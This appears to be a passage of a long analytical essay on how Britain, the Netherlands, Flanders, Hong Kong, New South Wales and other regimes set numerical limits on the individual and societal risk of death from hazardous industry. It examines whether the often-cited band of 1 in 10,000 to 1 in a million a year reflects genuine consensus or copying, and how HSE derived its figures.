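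That is a real judgement by people who would live with the result, and it should carry some weight. But staff had been applying the foreign criteria for more than two years when the volunteers first met, and a group in that position is more likely to confirm a working number than to invent another. In the formula, scrutiny lowers r, but not to zero. If it lowered r from 0.8 to 0.5 across five regimes, the five would count as 1.7 judgements instead of 1.2.

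Another reply is that a number's survival is some evidence in its favour. HSE set out its framework in 1988 to explain to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear station how it weighed risk against cost. Demeritt and colleagues find the principles behind it "remarkably resilient". The principles outlasted the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, which killed 167 people, and repeated attempts by ministers to deregulate, which failed partly because unions and employers both supported the system. The European Commission also challenged the rule that employers need only do what is reasonably practicable, and lost in the European Court of Justice in 2007.

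This is good evidence that the British found the approach workable. It is weaker evidence for the specific limits of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, because the court case and the political fights were about whether to balance risk against cost at all. Officials' reluctance to take blame could also keep a number in place, just as it encourages copying, because they usually have to defend a limit only when they change it.

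Authorities that had started from the landslide problem would probably have chosen different risk criteria. Strouth and McDougall find that limits of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million are generally unachievable for landslides, unless analysts ignore the rarest and largest slides or the authorities keep people out of the area. They have also seen residents stay in homes that the government had declared too dangerous. ALARP fits landslides badly too, because it suits a factory whose owner profits while the neighbours bear the risk, whereas a family living below a natural slope has both the benefit and the danger. In another summary, *Tools for Landslide Risk Management Decisions*, they write that people in British Columbia refer to the thresholds "without a clear understanding of their origin or limitations".

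### What each view predicts

The history of the numbers can help to decide between the three explanations, because each implies a different pattern.

| | Genuine consensus | Copying | Agreement smaller than it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivations | Most regulators worked out a figure before they adopted it | One or two did, and the rest gave no derivation or added one later | Regulators derived limits on different things |
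| Dates | The figures appear in several places before their regulators were in contact | The figures spread outwards from one or two early documents | Timing matters little, and differences persist after adoption |
| Citations | Mostly local accident records, surveys and inquiries | Mostly other regulators, and reviews of other regulators | Foreign figures, used for a different purpose |
| Fields outside the copying network | Limits fall close to the band once converted to the same unit | Limits scatter, or cluster around another precedent | Conversion pulls apart even the regimes that seemed to agree |

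Citations are the easiest of these to check but also the easiest to misread, because a regulator may cite a foreign figure merely to support a decision it had already made, or copy one without saying so. Regulators can also copy the reasoning behind a figure. According to Strouth and McDougall, the Swiss aim for a landslide risk of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year because that is around 1% of the lowest background risk of death in the population. The Danish consultant justified 1 in a million in the same way. Either the two countries arrived at the argument independently or one learned it from the other, and only the dates and documents could settle which.

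Fields outside the network provide the strongest test of copying, since regulators who never read HSE or the Dutch cannot have copied them. Such fields are hard to find. Dam safety is probably not one, because Strouth and McDougall list American dam agencies alongside HSE as users of 1 in 10,000, and dam regulators have also adopted ALARP. American cancer regulation and building codes are more promising, provided that their drafters worked from different precedents.

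## The case that national criteria differ more than the claim suggests

The band describes British practice accurately. Most of the other countries usually said to use it treat 1 in a million as the maximum risk a plant may impose on nearby homes. Hong Kong uses neither 1 in a million nor 1 in 10,000.

### What the surveys found

In a 2005 review of criteria in the European Union, the risk consultant Vladimir Trbojevic reported that only Britain used 1 in 10,000 a year, the top of the band, as its upper limit for the public. Elsewhere, by his account, the limit for existing sites was 1 in 100,000, and Dutch and Czech regulators held new sites to 1 in a million.

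Heidebrink and Reinders (2005), in *Synthesis document on WP 2*, covered eight countries for an EU research project and found "a large variety in methods and criteria". They mainly studied how companies connect workplace safety with the prevention of major accidents, so risk limits were a small part of their work. Greek law did not require companies to quantify risk to either workers or neighbours.

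The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 comparison, which reported a consensus on 1 in a million, also found "significant differences in acceptance criteria" among the seven countries and regions. Only Britain, the Netherlands and Flanders set numerical limits on individual risk. Of the other four, Finland was drafting rules under which no accident could be allowed to injure neighbours permanently or stop them from evacuating. An operator could leave an accident out of the analysis only by showing that the plant could always prevent it. Iceland kept homes 1,100 metres from the largest explosives stores.

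Criteria also differ between industries. *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* (Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues, 2010) covers nuclear power, European railways and offshore oil and gas. They report that Britain and the Netherlands apply the same criteria to every dangerous industry, whereas in many other countries the criteria depend on the industry. Norway's petroleum regulator leaves operators to set their own limits. Some chose a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the most exposed outsider and an objective of 1 in 10 million. Those figures are a hundredfold apart, as are the ends of the band, but each is a tenth of its British counterpart.

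German railway engineers reached a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year by an argument much like the Danish one. They started from the lowest natural death rate in rich countries, which they put at 2 in 10,000 a year for children aged 5 to 15. They assumed a person is exposed to 20 technical systems at once and allowed each system 5% of that rate. The Danish review also started from the death rate among children, but its baseline was half as high and it allowed only 1% of it. Its limit was therefore 1 in a million, ten times stricter than the German one.

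Nuclear regulators disagreed about what a criterion is for. According to Knochenhauer and colleagues, some countries wrote their criteria into law, while in others the regulator or the plant operators set them informally. Most regulators treated the figures as indicators and expected no enforcement action when a reactor missed one. Some used the same number as a limit for new reactors and an objective for old ones.

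### The national figures

Britain has two rows in the table below because HSE uses one set of figures to judge the risk from a plant and another to advise on building near it. The Czech and Hungarian rows come from Trbojevic's review. The Dutch and Flemish rows describe the rules in 2008, as the Danish Environmental Protection Agency recorded them.

The New South Wales figures come from the state Department of Planning's *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 4* (2011), which the NSW Planning Portal still directs developers to. The Western Australia Environmental Protection Authority published its own criteria for new hazardous industry.

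Singapore's rules are harder to reduce to one number. The National Environment Agency's *QRA criteria guidelines* (2024) set the limits on risk of death as a series of contours. The Major Hazards Department's *QRA info guide and assessment checklist* adds separate criteria for injury, for accidents that spread between plants and for occupied buildings. According to the Ministry of Manpower's *Quantitative Risk Assessment (QRA)* page, agencies may require an analysis for new premises and for existing ones being modified.

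| Regime | Figure per year | What it measures | Legal force | New or existing sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, risk from a plant | Ceiling of 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Death of a hypothetical person | Guideline; the legal duty is ALARP | Both |
| UK, land-use advice | Contours at 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million | A "dangerous dose" or worse to a typical resident | Advice to planning authorities | New development near a site |
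| Netherlands | 1 in a million for homes, schools and hospitals | Location-based risk | Binding limit; a target for scattered homes and small shops | Both, with 1 in 100,000 for existing sites until 2010 |
| Flanders | 1 in 100,000 for businesses, 1 in a million for residential areas, 1 in 10 million for schools and hospitals | Location-based risk | Government can refuse a permit or stop operations | Both |
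| Czech Republic | 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million | Individual risk | Limit | The first for existing sites, the second for new ones |
| Hungary | 1 in 100,000 | Individual risk | Upper limit | Existing |
| Hong Kong | 1 in 100,000 | Individual risk, allowing for time spent near the site | Government guideline | Both |
| New South Wales | 1 in a million for homes; 0.5 to 50 in a million for other uses | Location-based risk | Advisory target | New sites and new building; looser for existing industry |
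| Western Australia | 1 in a million in residential zones | Individual risk | One basis for advice to the environment minister | New |
| Singapore | Contours that depend on land type and sensitive neighbours | Death, with separate criteria for injury and other harms | Sites must comply | New sites and modified existing ones |

Only the first row contains the whole band.

### A floor in Britain and a ceiling elsewhere

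Suppose a plant exposes a nearby street to a risk of 2 in a million a year. A British inspector would place that near the bottom of the tolerable region and would expect the operator to take only precautions that were reasonably cheap. A Dutch official would find the plant in breach of the legal limit of 1 in a million, the same figure that Britain uses as roughly the level at which regulatory concern begins.

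New South Wales is closer to the Dutch side. Its planning department calls 1 in a million "the limit for risk acceptability" in residential areas. It assumes that residents are at home all day, every day, so the measure is location-based in practice. But the department tells planners to treat its criteria as targets, and to weigh a plant's economic and social benefits where the risk exceeds them. It is more lenient for existing industry. Councils should not normally add homes where the risk is above 1 in a million, but may do so if protective measures would bring it below that figure. They should add none where the risk is above 10 in a million. The department asks for a safety review of any existing plant that imposes more than 10 in a million, but does not say that such a plant must close.

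The New South Wales Department of Planning paper also includes the British figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million in its explanation of ALARP. The department says it endorses the general principle "without necessarily endorsing the HSE criteria". A reviewer who searched the paper for numbers could easily list New South Wales as using the whole band between those figures.

Hong Kong doesn't fit either pattern. The Hong Kong Planning Department sets a single maximum for a plant's individual risk, 1 in 100,000 a year, and no lower level at which that risk becomes broadly acceptable. It applies ALARP only to societal risk. *The Environment*, a government account of the earlier interim guidelines, gives the same limit for new installations and for development near existing ones. If an existing plant exceeds the guideline, a government committee considers how to reduce the risk. It can, for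 example, ask for a smaller stock of chemicals or stop a nearby public housing project.

These differences matter for the chemical store from the first section. The location-based risk at the nearby house is 1 in 100,000 a year, but the resident, who is at home 70% of the time, faces a risk of 7 in a million a year.

In Britain the risk from the store is well below the ceiling, and its owner only has to show that the risk is ALARP. The store also passes in Hong Kong, where the guideline takes account of the time the resident spends away. In the Netherlands the risk has been ten times the limit since 2010, unless the house is in an area with fewer than two homes per hectare, where the limit is only a target. In Flanders the result depends on how many homes are nearby, because officials count more than five homes as a residential area but don't count an isolated farmhouse. New South Wales would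 probably reject the store as a new project. If the store already existed, the risk at the house would be at the level above which no more homes should be built.

### Which buildings get extra protection

Regulators also disagree about who needs more protection than an ordinary resident. Flanders sets the limit for schools at a tenth of its limit for housing, and New South Wales sets it at half. The Netherlands puts schools and homes in the same category, and Hong Kong applies one limit to everyone. Published limits for schools therefore range from 1 in 10 million in Flanders to 1 in 100,000 in Hong Kong, a hundredfold difference.

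Definitions of vulnerable places vary as much as the numerical limits. Flemish officials did not count preschools or childcare centres as vulnerable, while New South Wales explicitly includes childcare. Britain gives extra protection to places where large crowds gather, such as sports grounds, whereas New South Wales accepts ten times as much risk at a sports ground as in a home because people spend little time there. Both positions are reasonable, since the British one reflects how many people one accident could kill and the Australian one reflects the risk to each person.

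The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's consultant found that most countries did not explain their choices. Some said schools and hospitals were hard to evacuate, but the consultant pointed out that many accidents happen too fast for anyone to evacuate. He thought it more important to protect hospitals and fire stations because other victims would need them. On that view, a hospital should be out of reach of even the worst accident, however unlikely.

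### The British "dangerous dose"

British land-use advice is hard to compare with the other figures because HSE calculates how often a typical resident would receive a "dangerous dose" of gas, heat or blast, rather than the risk of death. HSE defines a dangerous dose as one that would cause severe distress to everyone exposed, send some of them to hospital and kill about 1%.

HSE draws three contours around each site, at 10, 1 and 0.3 chances in a million a year of receiving such a dose or a worse one. These divide the surroundings into an inner, a middle and an outer zone. It then gives the proposed building a sensitivity level and looks up the answer:

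- Level 1, such as a factory: no objection in any zone.
- Level 2, such as houses: HSE advises against them in the inner zone.
- Level 3, such as a primary school or an old people's home: HSE advises against them in the inner and middle zones.
- Level 4, such as a large hospital or a football ground: HSE advises against them in all three.

A very large project can move up a level, and a very small one can move down. A big enough housing estate in the middle zone can therefore face an objection that a few houses there would not.

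The risk of death at a contour depends on how severe the doses are. If every dose at the 10-in-a-million contour were exactly the dangerous dose, about 1% of the people exposed would die, and the risk of death would be 1 in 10 million a year. If every dose were fatal, the risk would be 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE's threshold for new houses could therefore be anywhere from ten times stricter than the Dutch limit to ten times looser.

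In one version of the chemical store, the wind carries the gas to the house in one release out of ten, and the gas always kills. A resident who is always at home would receive a dangerous dose or worse 10 times in a million years. In another version, the gas always reaches the house but kills one person in ten, so the resident would receive such a dose 100 times in a million years. The risk of death is 1 in 100,000 a year in both versions, but the first house is on the edge of HSE's inner zone and the second is deep inside it.

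The Danish review called the British contours "approximately equivalent" to individual risk. That is fair for a gas that usually kills anyone it reaches, but for an accident that injures many people and kills few, treating the two as equivalent makes Britain look more lenient than it is.

A good argument for the British measure is that neighbours also care about being badly injured, and a contour based only on deaths leaves out that risk. New South Wales covers injury with separate criteria. For example, heat strong enough to injure people after 30 seconds should not reach homes more than 50 times in a million years, and gas that would seriously injure sensitive people should not reach homes more than 10 times in the same period.

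HSE has advised planners since 1972 and has used its present method since 2002, first through specialists and now mostly through a website that gives planning authorities the answer. Parts of its approach have become less purely probabilistic. After the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005, it added a zone extending 150 metres from the tank enclosures at large petrol stores, and it handles proposals there separately. According to the Danish review, it could also base its zones for fires and explosions on the consequences alone.

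The advice applies only to new development. HSE disregards existing buildings closer to the plant, on the principle that badly placed development does not justify more of it. Planning authorities can reject the advice, although the courts expect them to give it great weight, and HSE rarely asks ministers to take over the decision.

### Germany and France start from the accident

Germany's method does not use probabilities. Under a guideline from 2005, planners who know little about a future plant keep a fixed distance that depends on the chemical, from 200 metres for substances such as propane to 1,500 metres for chlorine. To set these distances, the guideline's drafters assumed a standard accident in which a hole of 490 square millimetres, equivalent to a break in a pipe 25 millimetres wide, opens in average weather and flammable gas ignites at once. They then calculated how far away the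 heat, blast or gas would fall below a chosen threshold.

When German planners know the details of a plant, they may assume a smaller hole and allow for the plant's safety equipment. They leave out the collapse of a whole tank and the delayed ignition of a large gas cloud. British and Dutch analysts include such events but give them low frequencies. The German distance could therefore be stricter or looser than the Dutch contour, depending on how much of a plant's risk comes from rare disasters.

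Until the early 2000s France also planned around the consequences of chosen accidents. After an explosion at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse killed 31 people in 2001, it adopted a method that takes some account of probability. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency describes the steps:

1. The operator lists the possible accidents and puts each in a frequency class from A, the most frequent, to E, the rarest.
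2. Analysts draw circles around the source to show where each accident would be "very serious", "serious" or "significant" for people. For a toxic gas, "very serious" means a concentration that would kill at least 5% of those exposed.
3. At each point on the map, they take the worst category that applies and add up the accidents that cause it. Ten accidents in class E count as one in class D.
4. A matrix converts the result into a planning zone.

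The owner of a house within the "very serious" circle of four class E accidents could require the authorities to buy it. With seven such accidents, the authorities could also force the owner to sell. They would not normally permit new houses in either case.

This resembles quantitative risk analysis but has important gaps. Analysts add up fires, explosions and toxic releases separately, so a house threatened by all three gets no stricter treatment for the combination. They ignore the wind and draw full circles, although a gas cloud drifts in one direction. They may also leave out some class E accidents if the plant has enough independent safeguards.

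France and Germany use different thresholds for harm. France sets the outer limit of serious harm from fire at a heat level of 3 kilowatts per square metre, while Germany uses a stricter 1.6. Germany is more lenient about direct injury from blast, where its pressure threshold is twice the French one.

A supporter of the consensus could reply that these methods reach similar results. The Danish consultant estimated that an accident typically affects only a tenth or a hundredth of the area within its reach, mostly because of wind direction. If planners keep houses out of reach of every accident likelier than 1 in 100,000 a year, each remaining accident would add no more than about 1 in a million a year to the risk at any one house. He thought the French boundary between four and five class E accidents was roughly at that level. His estimate supports the consensus in the French case, although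 a house could be within reach of several such accidents. It does not support the consensus in the German case, because the German guideline gives no frequency for its standard accident.

### Much larger gaps in societal risk

The differences are greater still for accidents that kill many people. For an accident with 50 or more deaths, HSE's proposed limit was once in 5,000 years, while the Dutch criterion is once in 2.5 million years and the Flemish criterion is once in 250,000 years. The British criterion is 500 times looser than the Dutch and 50 times looser than the Flemish.

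The British figure matches one other. Some operators on the Norwegian continental shelf limited the yearly frequency of accidents killing N or more outsiders to 1/(100 × N), which for 50 deaths is also once in 5,000 years. But at 1,000 deaths, the Norwegian formula permits one accident in 100,000 years, while the Dutch line permits one in a billion years. Hong Kong adds a cut-off designed to rule out accidents that kill more than 1,000 people, unless they are expected less than once in a billion years.

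Part of the gap arises because the criteria serve different purposes. The Dutch figures were targets that authorities had to consider when they issued permits, while the British figure marked the edge of the intolerable region, with ALARP still applying below it. New South Wales calls its societal criteria "indicative and provisional only". But such differences alone cannot explain a factor of 500. The Dutch and British governments disagreed widely about how unlikely a disaster has to be before a company may run the risk of it.

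### How far ALARP closes the gap

Britain's ceiling of 1 in 10,000 is the hardest figure in the table to reconcile with a consensus. Defenders of the consensus can reply that few British plants should impose a risk close to it, because ALARP still applies below the ceiling. HSE's benchmark for new nuclear stations is 1 in 100,000. If ALARP usually reduces risk to a tenth of the ceiling, British practice would match the European limit that Trbojevic found for existing sites.

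The Danish consultant did expect such an effect, and thought that most operators who followed the principle could reduce risk to a tenth of his proposed limits or less. But those Danish limits were already a hundred times stricter than the British ceiling. If operators in every country cut their risk to a tenth of the national limit, the countries would still differ by the same factor. The reply holds only if ALARP reduces risk more in Britain than its equivalents do elsewhere. That may be so when Britain is compared with the Netherlands, where Jongejan found operators and local authorities reluctant to go below the legal limit.

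ALARP also makes the remaining risk depend on the cost of reducing it. A British operator must take cheap precautions where they are available, which may bring the risk below the Dutch limit. But if the next improvement would be ruinously expensive, the operator may lawfully impose a risk of 5 in 100,000, which is 50 times the Dutch limit. The British system therefore cannot guarantee neighbours the same protection as the Dutch one, even if the average British plant is just as safe.

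A second reply is that the main limits for ordinary residents all lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, a factor of 100. The calculated risk for a plant may be wrong by a factor of ten, so regulators can hardly be expected to agree more closely than that. This uncertainty is a good reason to ignore the difference between 1 in a million and 3 in a million.

The hundredfold difference between the British ceiling and the Dutch limit is too large to ignore. In a town of 100,000 people who all faced the maximum permitted risk, the British ceiling would allow ten deaths a year and the Dutch limit one death a decade. The range between them also includes almost any limit that a government might seriously consider. A regulator could hardly allow an annual risk of death much above 1 in 10,000, which is about the risk that driving used to carry, and would struggle to show compliance with a limit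 far below 1 in a million.

The case for agreement is much stronger when limited to decisions about whether to allow a new chemical plant near homes, or new homes near a plant. The Netherlands, Flanders, the Czech Republic, New South Wales and Western Australia all use 1 in a million for at least part of that decision. Hong Kong uses 1 in 100,000, and HSE's threshold for houses is equivalent to between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. All seven are within a factor of ten of 1 in a million. For existing plants, the criteria range from 1 in a million in the Netherlands to 1 in 10,000 in Britain, and no other regime in the table shares the British ceiling.

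## How Britain arrived at its two numbers

Among the countries compared, only Britain lets a plant impose a risk as high as 1 in 10,000 a year on a member of the public. HSE explained that ceiling, and the lower figure of 1 in a million, in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*. The derivation takes up seven short paragraphs of the 1992 edition. It starts from deaths at work, and HSE divided the limit for workers by ten to get the limit for the public.

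### Flixborough, Canvey Island and Sizewell

British factory inspectors first warned in 1967 that large chemical plants could cause disasters. In 1974 an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 workers, and the new Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, set up an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. The committee produced three reports, the first in 1976. *Recommendations on land use*, a report from the investigation into the Buncefield explosion, describes statements in them as "seminal" for HSE's advice to planners. The committee quoted a study group on risk assessment at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, which reported in 1983. HSE also used the study group's figures for dangerous sports and medical treatment when it compared everyday risks.

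The best political test of a British risk figure in these years concerned societal risk. HSE reported in 1978 and 1981 on ten hazardous installations around Canvey Island. It calculated that, after safety improvements, an accident killing 500 people was likely about once in 5,000 years. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE later based its limit of one accident killing 50 people in 5,000 years on this decision, allowing for better technology and for applying the limit to one site instead of ten. HSE cited no comparable decision by ministers or Parliament when it derived its limits on individual risk.

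Those limits came out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear station. Its inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of individual and societal risk from nuclear power. He wrote that public opinion "should underlie the evaluation of risk". According to HSE, people had until then usually left such questions to experts, some of whom thought that a public discussion would only provoke objections. The growing influence of public opinion on British safety regulation helped Layfield's case. The University of Reading's *Conference presentations next week*, a blog post about historians' research, dates that growth to the mid-1980s and links it partly to the Chernobyl disaster and a series of fatal accidents in Britain.

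HSE published its first edition in February 1988, invited comments and released all of them that November. It revised the text in 1992, after a second nuclear inquiry. The outside advisers HSE thanked in that edition were scientists, regulators and the chairman of Air Products, an industrial gas company. HSE wrote that the final judgement about a risk belongs to the people who have to bear it, but it cited no survey of those people to support either number.

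### The limit for workers

HSE began with workers. It judged that about 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk of death that any substantial group in British industry ordinarily accepted, although fishermen and small groups such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers faced more. It therefore adopted that figure as the most that a large category of workers should face for any large part of their working lives.

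This step has better evidence than the rest of the derivation because officials count deaths at work, but the evidence is still rough. HSE said that gaps in the statistics made it hard to estimate the risk in the most dangerous jobs, such as work on offshore rigs, at the coalface and on roofs. It also treated the risks workers ran as accepted, though a miner in a town with one pit may have had little choice, just as Tingvall's road users had little say in how safe the roads were.

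Later figures suggest that the limit of 1 in 1,000 was generous. HSE put the average yearly risk of death at work in 1999–2000 at 1 in 12,984 in farming and forestry, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying and 1 in 21,438 in construction. These averages include people in safe jobs, so some smaller groups may still have faced a risk close to 1 in 1,000. HSE kept the limit while acknowledging that even the most hazardous industries were normally well below it.

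### Dividing by ten

HSE derived its limit for the public from its limit for workers in one sentence. It wrote that if the limit for a worker is 1 in 1,000, the limit for a member of the public "could not be less than ten times lower", which gives 1 in 10,000. Strictly read, this sets a minimum reduction, and HSE chose the most lenient figure it allowed. A limit of 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 100,000 would also have satisfied it.

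HSE said neighbours should get more protection than workers because workers know about the risks they run and have some choice about them, whereas the public has no choice and includes people who are especially susceptible to harm. *Application of risk based strategies to workers health and safety protection* (Rimington, McQuaid and Trbojevic, 2003) adds that workers have training and benefit directly from the job. Rimington was HSE's director general in 1992 and chaired the group that wrote the revised edition, so the paper is close to an inside account.

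These are good reasons for a lower public limit, but they don't explain why it should be ten times lower instead of three or thirty. In HSE's planning advice, the outer contour for the most vulnerable people, at 0.3 in a million, is about three times stricter than the one for ordinary housing. If that difference means vulnerability justifies a factor of about three, the lack of choice and benefit would have to justify another factor of about three to make ten. That is plausible, but HSE made no such calculation.

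The factor of ten probably came from radiation protection. When HSE explained why the public limit should be lower, it referred readers to its explanation of the legal limits on radiation dose, which were 50 millisieverts a year for workers and 5 for the public. HSE also wrote in 2001 that its upper limits "reflect agreements reached at international level", which would fit dose limits much better than statistics on British miners. If so, the factor is a convention that HSE took from another set of rules.

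Those rules were already changing. Scientists had raised their estimates of the harm from radiation, and HSE's 1992 edition describes tighter working limits alongside the legal ones. Converting the doses into yearly risks with the standard model allows a comparison with the tolerability limits:

| Limit in 1992 | Workers | Public | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum dose | 50 mSv, or 1 in 400 a year | 5 mSv, or 1 in 4,000 a year | 10 |
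| Dose limit in practice | 20 mSv, or 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 mSv, or 1 in 20,000 a year | 20 |
| HSE's tolerability limit | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year | 10 |

The practical limit for workers matches HSE's figure of 1 in 1,000. The practical limit for the public, which government departments applied as a long-term average, is half HSE's ceiling of 1 in 10,000. If HSE had used the newer ratio between worker and public limits, its public ceiling would have been 1 in 20,000.

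In the text, HSE mentions road deaths only after it has reached its ceiling of 1 in 10,000, which it says would "as it happens" equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Baybutt is right that HSE made the comparison, but HSE used it to check the ceiling, not to derive it. This helps to explain why the ceiling stayed the same when British roads became safer.

HSE could easily find a familiar risk to match its figure, and could have done so for any power of ten between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 million a year. An earlier table in the document lists everyday risks at each of those steps, from solo rock climbing to lightning. The climbing figure assumes five hours on the rocks every weekend, or 260 hours a year. The Royal Society group had taken a risk of 1 in 25,000 an hour from British data for 1961, which gives about 1 in 96 a year.

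### One in a million

HSE was more tentative about the lower figure. It wrote that the broadly acceptable level "might be taken to be" 1 in a million a year, because this would add very little to the ordinary risks of life. It compared the figure with the risk of being electrocuted at home, and said such a risk doesn't worry people or change their behaviour, provided they get some benefit and someone takes proper precautions.

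The first part of this argument is simple arithmetic. HSE gave the average chance of dying within a year at several ages, and each end of the band adds the following to it:

| Person | Chance of dying within a year | Increase from 1 in 10,000 | Increase from 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 20 | 1 in 1,100 | 11% | 0.11% |
| Man aged 40 | 1 in 600 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Woman aged 60 | 1 in 110 | 1.1% | 0.011% |
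| Man aged 60 | 1 in 65 | 0.65% | 0.0065% |

A risk of one in a million adds little to the chance of dying at every age in the table. The same argument would not justify the ceiling, which raises a young man's chance of dying by about a ninth. But the table gives no cutoff for what counts as small. A risk of 1 in 100,000 would raise a 20-year-old man's chance of dying by about 1%, and a regulator could reasonably call that small too.

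HSE later described a case that counts against the factual claim about behaviour. In the late 1990s the average risk to the public from gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide poisoning was 1 in 1.51 million a year, which is below the broadly acceptable level. People still worried about it, particularly when landlords skipped safety checks to save money. HSE responded with enforcement and publicity, and conceded that such concerns "override averaged numerical considerations". The case partly shows the limits of averages, since the tenants of careless landlords were in more danger than other people, but it also shows that people can worry a great deal about a hazard with a very low average risk.

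The lower figure also depends on the risk chosen for comparison. HSE chose electrocution, and acknowledged that 1 in a million a year was "not altogether negligible". Its own example of a risk that people treat as negligible was lightning, at 1 in 10 million a year, which would have made the band ten times wider. HSE argued in 2001 that electricity saves many more lives than it takes, for example by providing heat and running life-support machines. That is a good reason to accept the risk of electrocution, but the neighbours of a chemical store may get nothing comparable in return for their risk.

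One in a million was also convenient for the nuclear industry. HSE estimated that the normal operation of a nuclear station exposed people nearby to a risk of generally no more than 1 in a million a year. It also cited an earlier estimate that accidents at a plant that just met the original safety principles would give a hypothetical person in the most exposed position about the same risk of fatal cancer. If HSE had set the broadly acceptable level at 1 in 10 million, the risk from existing stations would have been well above it. HSE didn't give this as a reason for its choice, and the match may be a coincidence, but HSE was explaining a system of regulation that it already ran.

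### Barnes's stricter figure

The public inquiry into a proposed new station at Hinkley Point closely examined the 1988 edition. The inspector, Michael Barnes QC, reported in 1990. According to HSE, he largely accepted the document as a clear and accurate description of the risks and standards. But he proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for members of the public, ten times stricter than HSE's.

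HSE replied that Barnes was in effect saying what would make Hinkley Point acceptable to him, not setting a limit for every industrial plant in the country. It kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for any large plant in any industry, and relied on ALARP to bring most plants well below that. It adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because they could broadly achieve it and it was measurable. Rimington and colleagues write that ministers accepted the stricter figure for new stations, but date this to 1979, eleven years before Barnes reported.

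HSE had a practical argument for two figures. A ceiling for all of industry has to cover old plants that would be very expensive to rebuild, while the designers of a new nuclear station can aim for a lower risk from the start. But this argument is based on what plants can achieve, and the ceiling was supposed to mark the most risk that anyone should have to tolerate. People near an old chemical works are no more willing to accept risk, or able to withstand harm, than people near a new reactor.

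*The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a personal paper by Holmes, an HSE official, distinguishes safety limits based on everyone's equal right to protection, on a comparison of costs and benefits, and on what the best technology can do. This distinction helps to explain the disagreement. A ceiling that applies whatever the benefits looks like a matter of equal rights. HSE adopted Barnes's figure on technological grounds, though, because new stations could meet it.

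Barnes also suggested that the average risk to workers at a plant should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE declined to make this a standard, because a company could change the average by counting more or fewer temporary staff, contractors and people who don't work with radiation. HSE thought the figure was more useful as a check for managers.

HSE dropped one number that had appeared in the 1988 edition, the limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of reactors. It had concluded that nobody could say how many future reactors would be tolerable until their designs were known, and that ministers would have to decide on new stations one at a time.

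### From nuclear power to all workplace risks

HSE's 1989 criteria for building near chemical plants drew on the 1988 nuclear document, the Advisory Committee's ideas and ten years of HSE's own work on major hazards. Britain's nuclear and chemical criteria are therefore not independent judgements about how much risk people will tolerate.

In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE extended the framework to everything it regulated. It had published a draft in 1999 and received more than 150 responses, many on behalf of several organisations. It reported that most comments were favourable and that respondents accepted the framework as universally applicable. Nobody identified an area where the proposed criteria would cause difficulties.

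This is good evidence that people who dealt with HSE found the framework workable, but weak evidence for the numbers, because HSE said in the same document that the upper limits "rarely bite". Companies have little reason to object to a limit that almost none of them will reach. The 150 mostly organised responses also do not amount to the public opinion on which Layfield wanted to base the evaluation of risk.

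The 2001 text is also more guarded than the 1992 one about the upper limit. HSE said it had no upper limit that applied as widely as its lower figure, because a hazard may be intolerable for its effect on society even when the risk to each person is low. It repeated the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers and said that the public limit "is judged to be an order of magnitude lower", so the factor of ten was a judgement. HSE applied the lower figure of 1 in a million to both groups, so the public has a stricter standard than workers only at the upper limit.

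HSE and its former officials have also explained the limits in different ways. In 1992 HSE started from the risk that large groups of workers accepted. In 2001 it wrote that it had derived the upper limits for the activities that were hardest to control. In 2003 Rimington and colleagues wrote that the limits came from observing how people instinctively react to different levels of risk. All three accounts could be partly true, but only the first gives steps that a reader can check.

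Both documents are still in use. ONR hosts the 1992 edition on its website and still bases its objective for public radiation exposure on 1 in a million. In 2019 the energy company Vattenfall submitted the 2001 document to the planning examination for an offshore wind farm. HSE's *Highly flammable liquids*, guidance for the staff who assess safety reports, applies ALARP to on-site and off-site risks at both new and existing installations.

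The law on radiation is now stricter than the ceiling. The legal limit on public exposure from a nuclear site's normal operation has fallen from 5 millisieverts a year to 1, which government departments were already applying as a long-term average in 1992.

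## How the Netherlands arrived at one in a million

The Dutch limit of 1 in a million a year grew out of a dispute about gas tankers and filling stations. Ministers had explained the figure to parliament by 1985, three years before HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, so they cannot have copied it from that report. Others have since given several different explanations of its origin.

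### Figures in circulation in the 1970s

In 1975 a proposal to let tankers of liquefied natural gas into Rotterdam harbour led to talk of vapour clouds exploding with the force of an atomic bomb. According to *Introduction of the concept of risk within safety science in The Netherlands*, a history of the field, these wild projections made people want figures. Dutch factories and houses stand close together, and two explosions, at Flixborough and, in 1975, at Beek in the Netherlands, had just surprised the experts with the damage they did. The Dutch company DSM owned the Beek plant and part of the Flixborough one.

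Dutch specialists had already suggested acceptable levels of risk. In 1972 Buschmann, a chemical consultant at the Ministry of Social Affairs, called a risk of death of 1 in 10 million a year negligible. He had multiplied the accepted frequency of coastal flooding, once in 10,000 years, by a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that a flood would kill any given inhabitant. In 1975 Van Trier told a safety congress in Amsterdam that 1 in a million was the generally accepted level for voluntary risks. He wanted involuntary risks to be 1,000 times lower, at 1 in a billion a year.

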